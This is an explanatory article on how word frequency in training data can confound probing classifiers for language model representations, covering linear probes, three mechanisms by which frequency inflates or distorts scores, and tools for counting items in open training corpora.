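# Frequency Confounds in Probing Studies of Language Model Representations

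## What a probe measures and how frequency can mislead it

Probing is a method for finding what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher runs a set of words or sentences through a language model, records the internal vectors that the model computes for them, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each item from its vector alone. Common targets include part of speech, verb tense and, more recently, the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts well on items it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the vectors contain information about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used classifiers they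 called "probes" to compare the layers of a network.

A word's frequency in a model's training text often correlates with the property under study. A probe can then score well by distinguishing common words from rare ones, so a good score alone doesn't show that the vectors encode the property.

### Hidden vectors and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts the list based on the surrounding tokens (in models that generate text, only the tokens that came before), so the list for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden vector. A hidden vector in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, has 4,096 entries, according to *Emergent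 Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026).

A language model picks the next token using only the vector that its last layer produces at the last token of the prompt. A probe takes the same kind of vector, possibly from an earlier layer, as its only input from the model; *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) briefly reviews this set-up. Training sets the vector's entries to whatever helps the model predict text, and no entry is reserved for a property such as "noun" or "past tense". Belinkov names this opacity as a main reason researchers turned to probes.

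The simplest probe is linear. For a yes-or-no property it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden vector, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. A score above zero means yes. Training adjusts w and b to make the prediction error on labelled examples as small as possible, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. For a property with several values, such as part of speech, the probe has one set of weights per value and a final step that turns the scores into probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the general form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), with g standing for that final step.

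Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes where possible, because a flexible probe can learn much of the task itself, which makes a good score weaker evidence about what the vectors contain. However, a weak score from a linear probe does not prove that the information is missing. The survey on linear representations describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

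In a typical experiment on verb tense, researchers collect sentences, label each main verb as past or present, run the sentences through the model and store one vector per sentence at a chosen layer. They train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and they usually report the curve or its peak.

The peak score is harder to interpret. Belinkov imagines an experiment that ends in a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The number means very little without a comparison. If 85% of the test items are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" scores 85. Some researchers train the same probe on a randomised version of the model, and even then it decodes a good deal. Others set an upper bound from human performance or from a system built for the task. The choice of comparison determines which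 rival explanations can be ruled out, and beating the majority class does not rule out frequency.

### Decodable, encoded, used

Researchers draw three different claims from good probe scores, and they do not always say which one they mean. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the vectors of new items better than a sensible baseline. A stronger claim is that the model encodes the property in an accessible form, meaning that the vectors themselves separate items by this property clearly enough for a simple probe to detect it. The third is that the model uses the property, meaning that its later computation depends on the information, so changing the information would change the output.

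If the vectors encoded only word identity, a probe could still predict part of speech by memorising each word's label, a problem that control tasks address. Part of speech would be decodable even though the vectors did not group nouns together. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish between properties that can be computed from the vectors and properties that are encoded in them.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a property encoded in a model's representations is necessarily one the model uses for its task. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, while others of the same architecture saw an ordinary sample of equal size. They then probed both groups for tense. In one architecture, the probe scored 82.8%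 on the models trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the others, where guessing gives 50%. Results for subject and object number were similar, with gaps of less than three points in all the tests. The probe's training and test sets shared none of the words that reveal the property, so the probe could not have reached these scores by memorizing which words go with which label.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, tense accuracy in that architecture fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. One could object that the tense information may have been useful in the training that produced the word vectors. A test with artificial strings weakens this objection. The researchers inserted a letter at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though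 it was irrelevant to the task. These were small models of an older type, so the figures will not carry over to today's models, but the logic still applies because a model's vectors can contain information it doesn't use.

Evidence from newer models points the same way. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters to recover which word depends on which in a sentence. They then tested whether models with better probe scores also did better on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, where a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one the higher probability. Over the whole benchmark, none of the three probes' scores predicted the models' accuracy to a statistically significant degree. Two of them did so for one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "herself" with what they refer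 to, but a control probe with no syntactic training also predicted one of the grammatical tests, so the match may well be chance. Thirty-two models that mostly do well on the benchmark provide little data for detecting a correlation, and a missing correlation across models does not show that no model uses syntax, but it does show that we cannot infer a model's grammatical behaviour from a syntax probe's score.

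Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the model's vectors. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that a probe had found and measured how much worse the model then predicted words. Belinkov reports that a high probe score did not reliably go with a large drop in prediction performance. An unchanged output after removal does not prove that the information was unused, since the model may also hold it elsewhere.

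A model's representations can also contain the right information when its output is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, about 37 times the chance rate. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe into its component features in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a small preprint on a single model. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, while removing features that also mattered to the model's output changed up to 27%.

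### Frequency as a confound

Frequency can mislead a probing study at the step from "decodable" to "encoded", before the question of whether the model uses the property arises. A confound is a second variable that goes along with the property of interest in the data, so that either one could have produced the result. A variable can confound a probe only if it is linked to the labels and the vectors carry it in a form that the probe can exploit. Frequency therefore does not confound the probe if frequent and rare words are spread evenly over the classes, or if the vectors hold no trace of frequency.

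In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), a probe predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Since many words occur almost exclusively in one category, the probe may be detecting the word's identity rather than its category. Frequency can mislead a probe in a similar way. The most common English words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns, while rare words are largely nouns and names. Barez and colleagues use this link between frequency and part of speech to illustrate how a probe can succeed on a spurious cue. The vectors do carry traces of frequency, which enter by several routes.

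When a probe exploits frequency, its test accuracy is real, but the explanation for that accuracy is wrong. Ravichander and colleagues conclude more generally that a successful probe shows only that the vectors encode something correlated with the target property, and that the probe cannot isolate what that something is. This matters in practice when the correlation changes, for instance when somebody applies a probe developed on everyday vocabulary to technical text.

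### Three counts that go by the name of frequency

"Frequency" can mean several things in a probing study, and controlling one of them may leave the others untouched.

Pretraining frequency is how often an item occurs in the text that trained a language model. It varies between models because they learn from different text, so a word that is rare in general use can be common in one model's training data. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) therefore distinguishes two estimates of word frequency. One comes from a software library that pools many sources to approximate what an average English speaker encounters. The other counts how often the word had appeared in the training data of Pythia, a family of openly documented models, up to a given point in training.

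The co-occurrence count is how often two items appear together in the training text, and it matters most for facts. The number of passages containing both "France" and "Paris" is more informative about whether a model links the country with its capital than how common each word is. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo, another family of models with public training data. For a set of factual relations, they fitted linear maps from the vector of the subject (France) to the vector from which the model produces the answer (Paris). They scored each map by how often they could use it to edit the subject's vector and make the model give a different subject's answer. Map quality correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of the pairs, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object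 frequency. A study of factual knowledge that controls only for how common each name is therefore omits the count that correlated most strongly with map quality here.

Probe-set frequency is how often an item occurs in the data that trains the probe, while pretraining frequency is how often it occurs in the data that trained the language model. In a probe set made of running text, "table" might occur fifty times and "trowel" once, which gives the probe fifty chances to learn the label of "table". The two frequencies tend to rise together because most probe sets come from ordinary text. But in a word list that contains each noun once, all the nouns have the same probe-set frequency, and their pretraining frequencies still differ by factors of thousands.

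### A constructed example

In this hypothetical example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a researcher wants to know whether a model's vectors distinguish concrete nouns, which name things one can see or touch, from abstract ones. The test set has 500 nouns of each kind. Of the concrete nouns, 400 are frequent in the pretraining data (say, "table") and 100 are rare ("trowel"). Of the abstract nouns, 100 are frequent ("time") and 400 are rare ("probity"). The probe's training data have the same mix.

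A rule that labels frequent nouns concrete and rare nouns abstract classifies 800 of the 1,000 nouns correctly, an accuracy of 80%. The probe's accuracy is 86%. It classifies 95% of the frequent concrete and rare abstract nouns correctly, but 50% of the frequent abstract and rare concrete nouns.

| Group | Nouns | Correct by the frequency rule | Correct by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent concrete | 400 | 400 | 380 |
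| Rare abstract | 400 | 400 | 380 |
| Rare concrete | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Frequent abstract | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |

The result looks strong in a paper that reports only the total accuracy, because 86% is 36 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes of equal size. Averaging the accuracy over the two classes gives the same figure, because the probe is right on 430 of the 500 nouns in each. But the probe beats the frequency rule by only 6 points. On the 200 nouns that break the rule, it is right only half the time, as guessing would be, though a probe that followed the rule exactly would get them all wrong. It is therefore unclear how much of the 86% comes from concreteness and how much from frequency.

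## Three ways frequency changes a probe's score

A probe can score well by reading frequency from the vectors instead of the property, as in the example of concrete and abstract nouns (the shortcut). Frequency can also change a score when it has no link to the labels. Models tend to form better representations of items that appear often in their training data, so a property may be readable for common words and missing or garbled for rare ones (the quality effect). A probe can also memorise the labels of words that recur in its own training data.

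Each mechanism needs a different control. Giving every class the same mix of frequent and rare words keeps the probe from using frequency as a shortcut, but it does not improve the rare words' vectors or stop a word from appearing in both the probe's training and test data.

### The shortcut

Links between frequency and labels are common in ordinary text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted how often 215 countries and territories occur in the training text of OLMo-2, a later generation of the OLMo models. The logarithm of a country's count correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of its area. A probe trained to sort countries into large and small may therefore be detecting frequency rather than area. However, the log counts account for only about 38% of the variation in log area. France, for example, has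 three times as many mentions as Brazil but about a fifteenth of the area.

Chan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and asked them at many points in training which of two countries is larger. At each point they fitted a regression to predict the model's choice from the countries' relative frequency, their order in the prompt and their true areas. Around step 200, frequency was the best predictor, and the models picked whichever country they had seen more often. By step 1,000 this effect had largely faded, and true area came to matter only in models whose training data included enough practice sentences about the comparison. The study did not train probes on hidden vectors, but its results suggest that a probe for area on a checkpoint from step 200 could score well by reading frequency, which also drives the model's answers.

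The vectors must also carry frequency in a form that the probe can read. One reason they do lies in how a model scores candidate next tokens. It keeps an output table with one vector u for each token t in its vocabulary, and its score for t is the product u_t · h, where h is the final hidden vector. The probability of t is then proportional to exp(u_t · h). Before the model has learned anything about context, the best it can do is to predict each token as often as it occurs. If m is the average hidden vector and f_t is the share of the training text that token t makes up, this requires

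u_t · m = log f_t + constant

for every token. Unless the model has a separate adjustable constant for each token, its output vectors have to line up by log frequency along the direction m.

To look for such a direction, a researcher counts how often each token appears in a large body of text, takes logarithms, and fits a linear regression that predicts the log count from the token's vector. The regression weights are the frequency direction. In open models the prediction typically correlates at about 0.9 with the log count, even though the counts usually come from public web text rather than the model's own training data, which few developers release. The method also works on the input table, which holds the vectors that the first layer receives for each token.

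Training moves a token's input vector only when the token occurs, so the frequency direction in the input table may reflect how far each vector has moved from its random starting point rather than a count stored in the model. The confound is the same in either case, because a linear probe can set its weights w to that direction. Each layer changes the vector, so a direction from the input table may not be the one that carries frequency in layer 15. A researcher who wants to know whether a given probe could read frequency should fit the regression on the vectors that the probe receives.

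A token's frequency is also related to the length of its vector. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), earlier studies found that frequent tokens have much shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. But *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots length against frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, and the output vectors get longer as frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then get shorter for the most common tokens. The input vectors had hardly changed in length by that step. In the version of OLMo-1B that uses one table for both input and output, the lengths followed the output pattern. These results come from an early checkpoint of one small model, but they show that frequent tokens don't always have shorter vectors.

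A linear probe cannot compute a vector's length, but it can detect length indirectly if the vectors share a common direction, because longer vectors then have a larger component along it. If the vectors point in many different directions, only a more flexible probe can use length. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before training the probe removes the length information but leaves the frequency direction largely in place.

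A probe that relies only on frequency is highly accurate on items that follow the link between frequency and label, but scores below chance on the exceptions. If it classified countries by size, for example, it would call France large and Mongolia small. When the classes have the same frequency distribution, its score drops to chance. On ordinary data it can't beat the best frequency-only classifier, so a probe that clearly does must be using other information as well.

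### The quality effect

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a hypothetical token that never occurs in the training text, so its vectors are never updated and stay random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that the model's components respond to, so the token has almost no influence on the output. This argument holds for input vectors but not for output vectors, which do change because training lowers the score of every token that did not come next, including tokens that never occur. But a probe's information about a word starts with the input vector, and for a token the model has never seen, that vector contains no information about the token.

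Most items in a probing study lie between that token and "Paris". Merullo and colleagues measured how the quality of a representation changes across this range using linear relational embeddings, a method that Evan Hernandez and colleagues had applied to language models. The method tests whether a simple linear map can replace all of the model's computation between reading a subject and producing a fact about it.

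Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", preceded by a few completed examples about other musicians. Let s be the hidden vector of the subject, Miles Davis, at some middle layer, and let o be the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s by some complicated function F. Near any one musician s_i, a straight-line approximation will do:

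F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i (s − s_i)

Here J_i is the Jacobian, a table that records how much each entry of o changes when one entry of s changes slightly. Each musician has a slightly different J_i. The method averages over eight of them:

W = average of J_i

b = average of (F(s_i) − J_i s_i)

The result is one map for the whole relation, o ≈ βWs + b. The factor β corrects for a slope that would otherwise be too small, and Merullo and colleagues chose it separately for each relation.

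Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map yields the same next token as the full model. Causality is the success rate of edits to the subject's vector, s. Researchers find an edit by running the map backwards to get the change in s that should, for example, turn "trumpet" into "guitar". Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to nearly everything, as models do early in training.

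The map has the same form as a linear probe, but W is computed from the model's own derivatives, not trained on labels. A low score therefore can't come from too little probe training data, and with only eight examples per relation, a high score is very unlikely to come from memorised answers. This makes the method a fairly clean test of the vectors themselves, although we can only infer that its results apply to trained probes.

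The study covered 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 distinct subjects and objects in total. The models were OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence count and causality. They also looked for the count above which a relation reliably gets a good map, defined as one with a mean causality above 0.9.

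| Model | Average subject-object co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the rounded figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B.) Within the OLMo family, the smaller model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one. GPT-J was trained on different text, so its lower threshold doesn't show that it learns more efficiently.

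The thresholds seem to reflect how often pairs have co-occurred so far, rather than the model's general improvement during training. Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints from OLMo's training. Relations whose pairs had already co-occurred often enough had good maps after 41 billion tokens, when the 7B model had completed only about 2% of its training steps.

The relation between a star and its constellation is the most instructive one for probing studies. With a few examples in the prompt, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. The star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average, far below any of the thresholds. The model can evidently retrieve these facts, but a single linear map does not capture how it does so. A researcher who trained a linear probe for constellations might therefore conclude that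 the model lacks information that it usually uses correctly.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that co-occurrence causes linear representations, and the most recent follow-up gives reason for caution. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of map for 28 relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence count, 0.57 with object frequency, and 0.14 with subject frequency, which is indistinguishable from zero. Object frequency therefore ranked above co-occurrence count, the reverse of the earlier result.

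The two studies are hard to compare directly because Rohweder and colleagues scored faithfulness where the earlier study scored causality, correlated ranks, and counted whole documents. With 28 relations, a correlation of 0.46 has a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.57 means little. Both studies found a positive link between map quality and how often the pair co-occurs, but neither establishes how strong the link is or which count to control for.

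Rohweder and colleagues also found a better predictor than any of these three counts. They estimated what the model is likely to produce after the neutral prompt "X is known for", which gives no information about the relation, and recorded how highly the eventual answer ranked. This rank correlated at 0.74 with faithfulness. They interpret this to mean that a linear map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. Frequent mention could plausibly make an answer prominent, but so could being what the entity is famous for.

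Their results also suggest another explanation for the constellations, which is that the vector may represent the wrong thing. Many stars have names like "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" stands for Cancer. For this star, the top associations in the estimate included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. Rare names are more prone to such mix-ups, so part of the apparent effect of low frequency may come from ambiguity, and controlling for frequency alone will not remove that part.

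The country comparisons give stronger evidence of cause and effect because Chan and colleagues changed the training data. In ordinary text, a few countries account for most mentions. When the researchers resampled both the text and the practice sentences so that all countries appeared about equally often, the models started comparing countries by true area sooner and did so more consistently. This is consistent with the models having seen too few mentions of rare countries. But equal counts also removed the models' tendency to pick the more familiar country, which may be why they improved. Even late in training, models trained on ordinary text were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent of the two countries.

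The quality effect makes a probe's accuracy rise with pretraining frequency within every class. Unlike the shortcut, it remains after frequency matching, so the score depends on whether the matched words are common or rare. A probe may score 90% on matched common words and 55% on matched rare words, and both scores would be correct for those words. The quality effect can also make comparisons between properties misleading. If a probe recovers capitals better than mothers' names, this may be because capitals appear near their countries far more often than mothers appear near their famous children.

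### A case where frequent words did worse

More exposure to a word doesn't always improve a probe's score. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) shows this for BERT, a 2018 model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky trained probes to tell which word a vector came from. They split 24,000 words among 24 classifiers, each choosing among 1,000 words. They trained each classifier on one example of each word and tested it on ten others.

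The probes were right 90% of the time overall, and most of the errors were on common words. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training data and 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. Common words tend to have many meanings, and words with more than ten dictionary senses had an error rate of 34%, against 4% for words with one sense. Common words also have more scattered vectors. For 500 words, the researchers took ten occurrences each and measured the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing the ten vectors. The radius correlated at 0.63 with log frequency. If a word's vectors spread widely, a single training example is a poor guide to the rest. The two explanations overlap, since a word with many senses will have scattered vectors, and the study does not separate them.

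The result depends partly on the task. The probe had to recognise a word in any context, which is harder when the word's vector also carries a lot of information about that context. That information might help a probe for a property that depends on context, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Using a single training example probably matters too, since a classifier trained on fifty examples of "out" would have seen more of the variation in its vectors.

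A result in the same paper points the other way. Names of African and South American countries, which are rarer in BERT's training data, have smaller spheres than names of North American and European ones, but their vectors are also more similar to one another. A rare word's vectors can thus form a compact cloud close to its neighbours' clouds, while a frequent word's vectors form a wide cloud far from the others. How well a probe separates words depends on both the width of the clouds and the distance between them, and frequency affects both. Studies therefore need to measure the sign of the quality effect for each property and model, even though most of the evidence on factual knowledge points to better scores for frequent items.

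### Memorising the probe's own words

The remaining mechanism comes from the probe's training data and need not involve the language model's pretraining text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs on sentences from a newspaper and tests it on other sentences from the same newspaper. Most words in the test sentences will also appear in the training sentences, so the probe can score well on them by recognising each word and repeating its usual label.

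A linear classifier over vectors with d entries can assign any labels to d + 1 points, or 4,097 points for vectors with 4,096 entries, as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). If every occurrence of a word had the same vector, a linear probe could memorize arbitrary labels for about four thousand words without finding anything that nouns have in common.

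Real vectors vary with context, so each word is a cloud of points, and a probe can recognise the word only if its cloud is compact enough. Most clouds seem to be, since Zhou and colleagues' identity probe in BERT reached 90% with one example per word. Their result also implies that memorising from a few examples works best for rare words, whose clouds are compact. The most common words have wider clouds but supply many more examples.

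A probe can score highly by memorising labels. For example, if 90% of the test words also occurred in its training data, and it recalls the right label for 95% of those and guesses on the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. A reader could not tell from this score that the probe has not learned to identify nouns in general.

A probe that memorises word labels should score higher on words that occurred in its training data than on words that did not. If it only memorises, it should score at chance on the unseen words. Its errors will also be concentrated on the less common uses of ambiguous words. For example, a probe that has stored "run" as a verb will get it wrong wherever it is a noun.

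Memorisation is easy to mistake for the quality effect. Words that are frequent in the pretraining data tend to be frequent in the probe set too, so accuracy rises with both frequencies whichever effect is responsible. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to compare words of similar pretraining frequency, only some of which appeared in the probe's training data.

### The noun example again

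Different combinations of the three mechanisms can produce the same score. For example, the probe scored 86% on the constructed set of 1,000 nouns. Each noun occurred only once, so if the training and test nouns are different words, memorisation cannot have contributed to that score, which leaves the shortcut and the quality effect.

To illustrate the quality effect, suppose the vectors of frequent nouns encode concreteness clearly enough for 95% accuracy and the vectors of rare nouns don't encode it at all. Four fifths of the rare nouns in the probe's training data are abstract, so the probe does best to set its constant b slightly below zero. It then answers "abstract" whenever the vector gives no signal, instead of guessing at random.

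| Group | Nouns | Shortcut only | Quality effect only | The probe in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent concrete | 400 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Rare abstract | 400 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Rare concrete | 100 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Frequent abstract | 100 | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 87.5% | 86% |

The quality effect alone gives a score of 87.5%, slightly higher than the probe's, even though half the nouns in this scenario have vectors with no information about concreteness. That score is also 7.5 points above the frequency rule's, so beating the frequency rule does not show that the property is readable throughout the vocabulary.

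The two mechanisms predict scores within a few points of each other on 900 of the 1,000 nouns. They differ on the 100 frequent abstract nouns, such as "time", where the shortcut would produce no correct answers and the quality effect would produce 95. The probe got 50 right, which neither mechanism would produce alone. A probe that relied partly on frequency and partly on a real signal for concreteness could get that score, but 50 correct answers out of 100 are weak evidence for how much it relied on each. A better estimate would require more words like "time".

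## Counting how often an item appeared in training

To get a pretraining frequency for each item in the probe set, a researcher lists the strings that refer to the item, counts their matches in the model's training text, and reads a sample of the matches to check that they refer to the right thing. The researcher then stores the raw count and its logarithm with the item.

Counting how often an item appeared in training is possible only when the training text is open. OLMo was trained on Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens. Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 1.3 terabytes of mostly English text. Studies of models with undisclosed training text rely on proxies.

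### Searching an open corpus

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) released WIMBD, a toolkit for searching a corpus and counting what it contains. Its search tool returns the number of documents that contain a string, or a combination of strings joined by "and" and "or". Its counting tool reads the whole corpus and tallies every word or short sequence. To save memory, it can store each sequence's count under a short code computed from the sequence. Sequences with the same code share a count, so the counts reported for common sequences are upper bounds.

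*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a search engine for exact sequences of tokens, counts occurrences instead of documents. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All the places where "University of Washington" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The engine finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and gets the count from the distance between them. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches raw characters, so it needs no tokenizer, but it is slower because it compresses the index heavily.

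Merullo and colleagues wrote Batch Search because searching a finished corpus does not show which text a model had been trained on by a given step. OLMo's developers provide tools to rebuild the training batches in order. Batch Search goes through each sequence in these batches, the fixed-length stretch of tokens that the model processes at once, and records where each term on a list appears. It counts two terms as co-occurring if they appear in the same sequence.

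| Tool | What it counts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| WIMBD, search | Documents containing a string or combination of strings | A few days to index a large corpus; index about twice the size of the text |
| WIMBD, counting | Words and short sequences across a corpus | 9 minutes and $1.40 to find the most common words in C4, a web corpus of 154 billion tokens |
| Infini-gram | Occurrences of a token sequence | About 48 hours to index 1.4 trillion tokens; 7 bytes per token; under 20 milliseconds per count |
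| Infini-gram mini | Occurrences of a string of characters | Index about 44% of the size of the text; up to 0.4 seconds for a short string |
| Batch Search | Training sequences containing a term or pair, up to any step | 900 CPUs for about a day, for 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens |

Probing studies can often get these counts with little effort because Infini-gram's developers host several indexes. An example in its *API Endpoint* documentation took about 0.7 seconds to count 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, an open web corpus. At that speed, 10,000 items would take about two hours. Batch Search, by contrast, must reread the text for each new list of terms.

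Merullo and colleagues checked Batch Search against WIMBD for OLMo's final checkpoint. The two sets of co-occurrence counts correlated at 0.99, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94, or about 94 co-occurrences in training sequences for every 100 that WIMBD found in documents. WIMBD's counts are higher because many documents are longer than a training sequence. If "France" appears on the first page of a book and "Paris" on the last, WIMBD counts a co-occurrence even though the two words fall in different training sequences. Elazar and colleagues report that the longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, and whole-document counting treats every pair of terms in it as co-occurring.

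Whole-document counting can also undercount, because a document that mentions a pair in five separate sequences counts once. The slope of 0.94 reflects the net effect of both errors, and counts for individual pairs may be further off. WIMBD is accurate enough to separate common facts from rare ones for fully trained models, and Merullo and colleagues used it for GPT-J, whose training batches they could not reconstruct.

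### Choosing what to count

A probe on the model's input embeddings should use token counts, since each embedding belongs to one token. Deeper in the model, the item is usually a word or a name that spans several tokens. A researcher who probes the vector at the last token of "probity" and uses that token's count, perhaps the count of "ity", would treat a rare word as a common one. Whole-word counts avoid this and allow comparisons between models that split words differently. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses word-level counts from infini-gram for that reason.

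Token counts also require an index made with the model's own tokenizer. Infini-gram hosts a 4.6-trillion-token index of OLMo 2's training text, but the index uses Llama 2's tokenizer, so it can count words but not OLMo 2's own tokens.

Exact matching causes several errors. In a character-level index, "Niger" also matches the start of "Nigeria". Subtracting the count for "Nigeria" corrects this. A similar problem can arise in a token index if the longer word begins with the same tokens. Counts for names should be case-sensitive, to distinguish "Turkey" from "turkey". For ordinary nouns, it makes sense to add the counts for "table", "Table" and "TABLE".

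People and places also have aliases. Merullo and colleagues count 27,094 occurrences of "Princess Diana" in the Pile, which misses passages that call her "Lady Di" or "Diana, Princess of Wales". A search for the constellation "Boötes" misses texts that spell it "Bootes". Researchers can sum the counts of all known aliases if no alias contains another. Otherwise, the sum would count some passages twice.

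Ambiguous names inflate counts. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked language models about films, songs and basketball players. They discarded film and song questions involving a name that occurred more than 6,000 times, because names that common were often ambiguous. This rule is simple, but it also removes items whose names are common because the items are famous. Where time allows, a better check is to read twenty of the passages behind a count, which Infini-gram can retrieve.

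For facts, researchers count how often the subject and object appear together, as a proxy for how often the text states the fact. The proxy is imperfect because a passage that contains "France" and "Paris" may be about a football match and never mention that Paris is the capital. Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier work by Hady Elsahar and colleagues, who found the proxy quite accurate for factual relations. It is less convincing for commonsense relations, since a model can learn what a historian is without seeing "researching history" and "historian" together. Across eight commonsense relations in OLMo-7B, co-occurrence count correlated with causality at 0.42, compared with 0.82 for the factual ones. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the count and how much from the relations themselves.

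A researcher without Batch Search can estimate an item's count at an intermediate checkpoint by scaling its count in the full corpus. If the model has read a share p of a well-shuffled corpus, an item with total count c has occurred about pc times, with a standard deviation of about √(pc). Scaling works well for frequent items but poorly for rare ones. After 2% of training, an item with 100,000 occurrences in the full corpus has appeared about 2,000 times, give or take 45. An item with 500 occurrences has appeared about 10 times, give or take 3, and the real spread is wider because names cluster in a few documents.

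*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) uses full-corpus counts throughout training, because counting only the data seen so far would make little difference for the most common sequences. Its counts exclude sequences that cross the boundary between two training chunks, because the model never saw them whole.

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the count because ratios matter more than differences. Going from 10 mentions to 100 is likely to change what a model learns about a person far more than going from 1,000,000 to 1,000,090. Using log(1 + c), where c is the count, keeps the value defined for items that never occur. Zeros are worth checking, though, because the search may have used the wrong spelling. Ni and colleagues set missing popularity and co-occurrence values to zero, which groups entities absent from their sources with entities that the lookup failed to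 match.

### Stand-ins when the training text is closed

Wikipedia page views are the usual measure of popularity for people, places and works. Unlike string counts, they distinguish entities that share a name, such as Mercury the planet and mercury the metal, because each has its own article. However, they measure what readers look up rather than what writers mention. They jump when a person dies or a film comes out, so views from a recent month may be a poor guide to text collected years earlier. They also give no co-occurrence counts, and most ordinary words have no article.

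Word-frequency lists, like the pooled estimate in the study of surprisal and metaphor, cover ordinary words but few names. Their frequencies can also differ from those in a model's training text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which contains large amounts of program code, court opinions and medical papers, so words such as "plaintiff" are probably more frequent there than in a general list.

Another option is to use counts from an open corpus and assume that the closed corpus resembles it. Elazar and colleagues compared the distributions of common words across ten corpora. The Pile, C4, RedPajama and three other broad collections had quite similar distributions, but collections of scientific papers, program code and image captions differed from all of them. For example, BMW and Toyota rank about 900th among words in the captions but below 6,000th in C4.

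This similarity supports borrowing counts from open corpora for common words if the closed model learned mostly from web text. But the comparison covered only the 10,000 most common words of each corpus, and the similarity partly reflects shared sources, since half of RedPajama's distinct documents also appear in C4. Counts of rare names could differ much more. A simple check is to count the probe items in two open corpora and correlate the logarithms of the counts. If the correlation is weak, neither corpus is likely to be a good guide to the closed model's training data.

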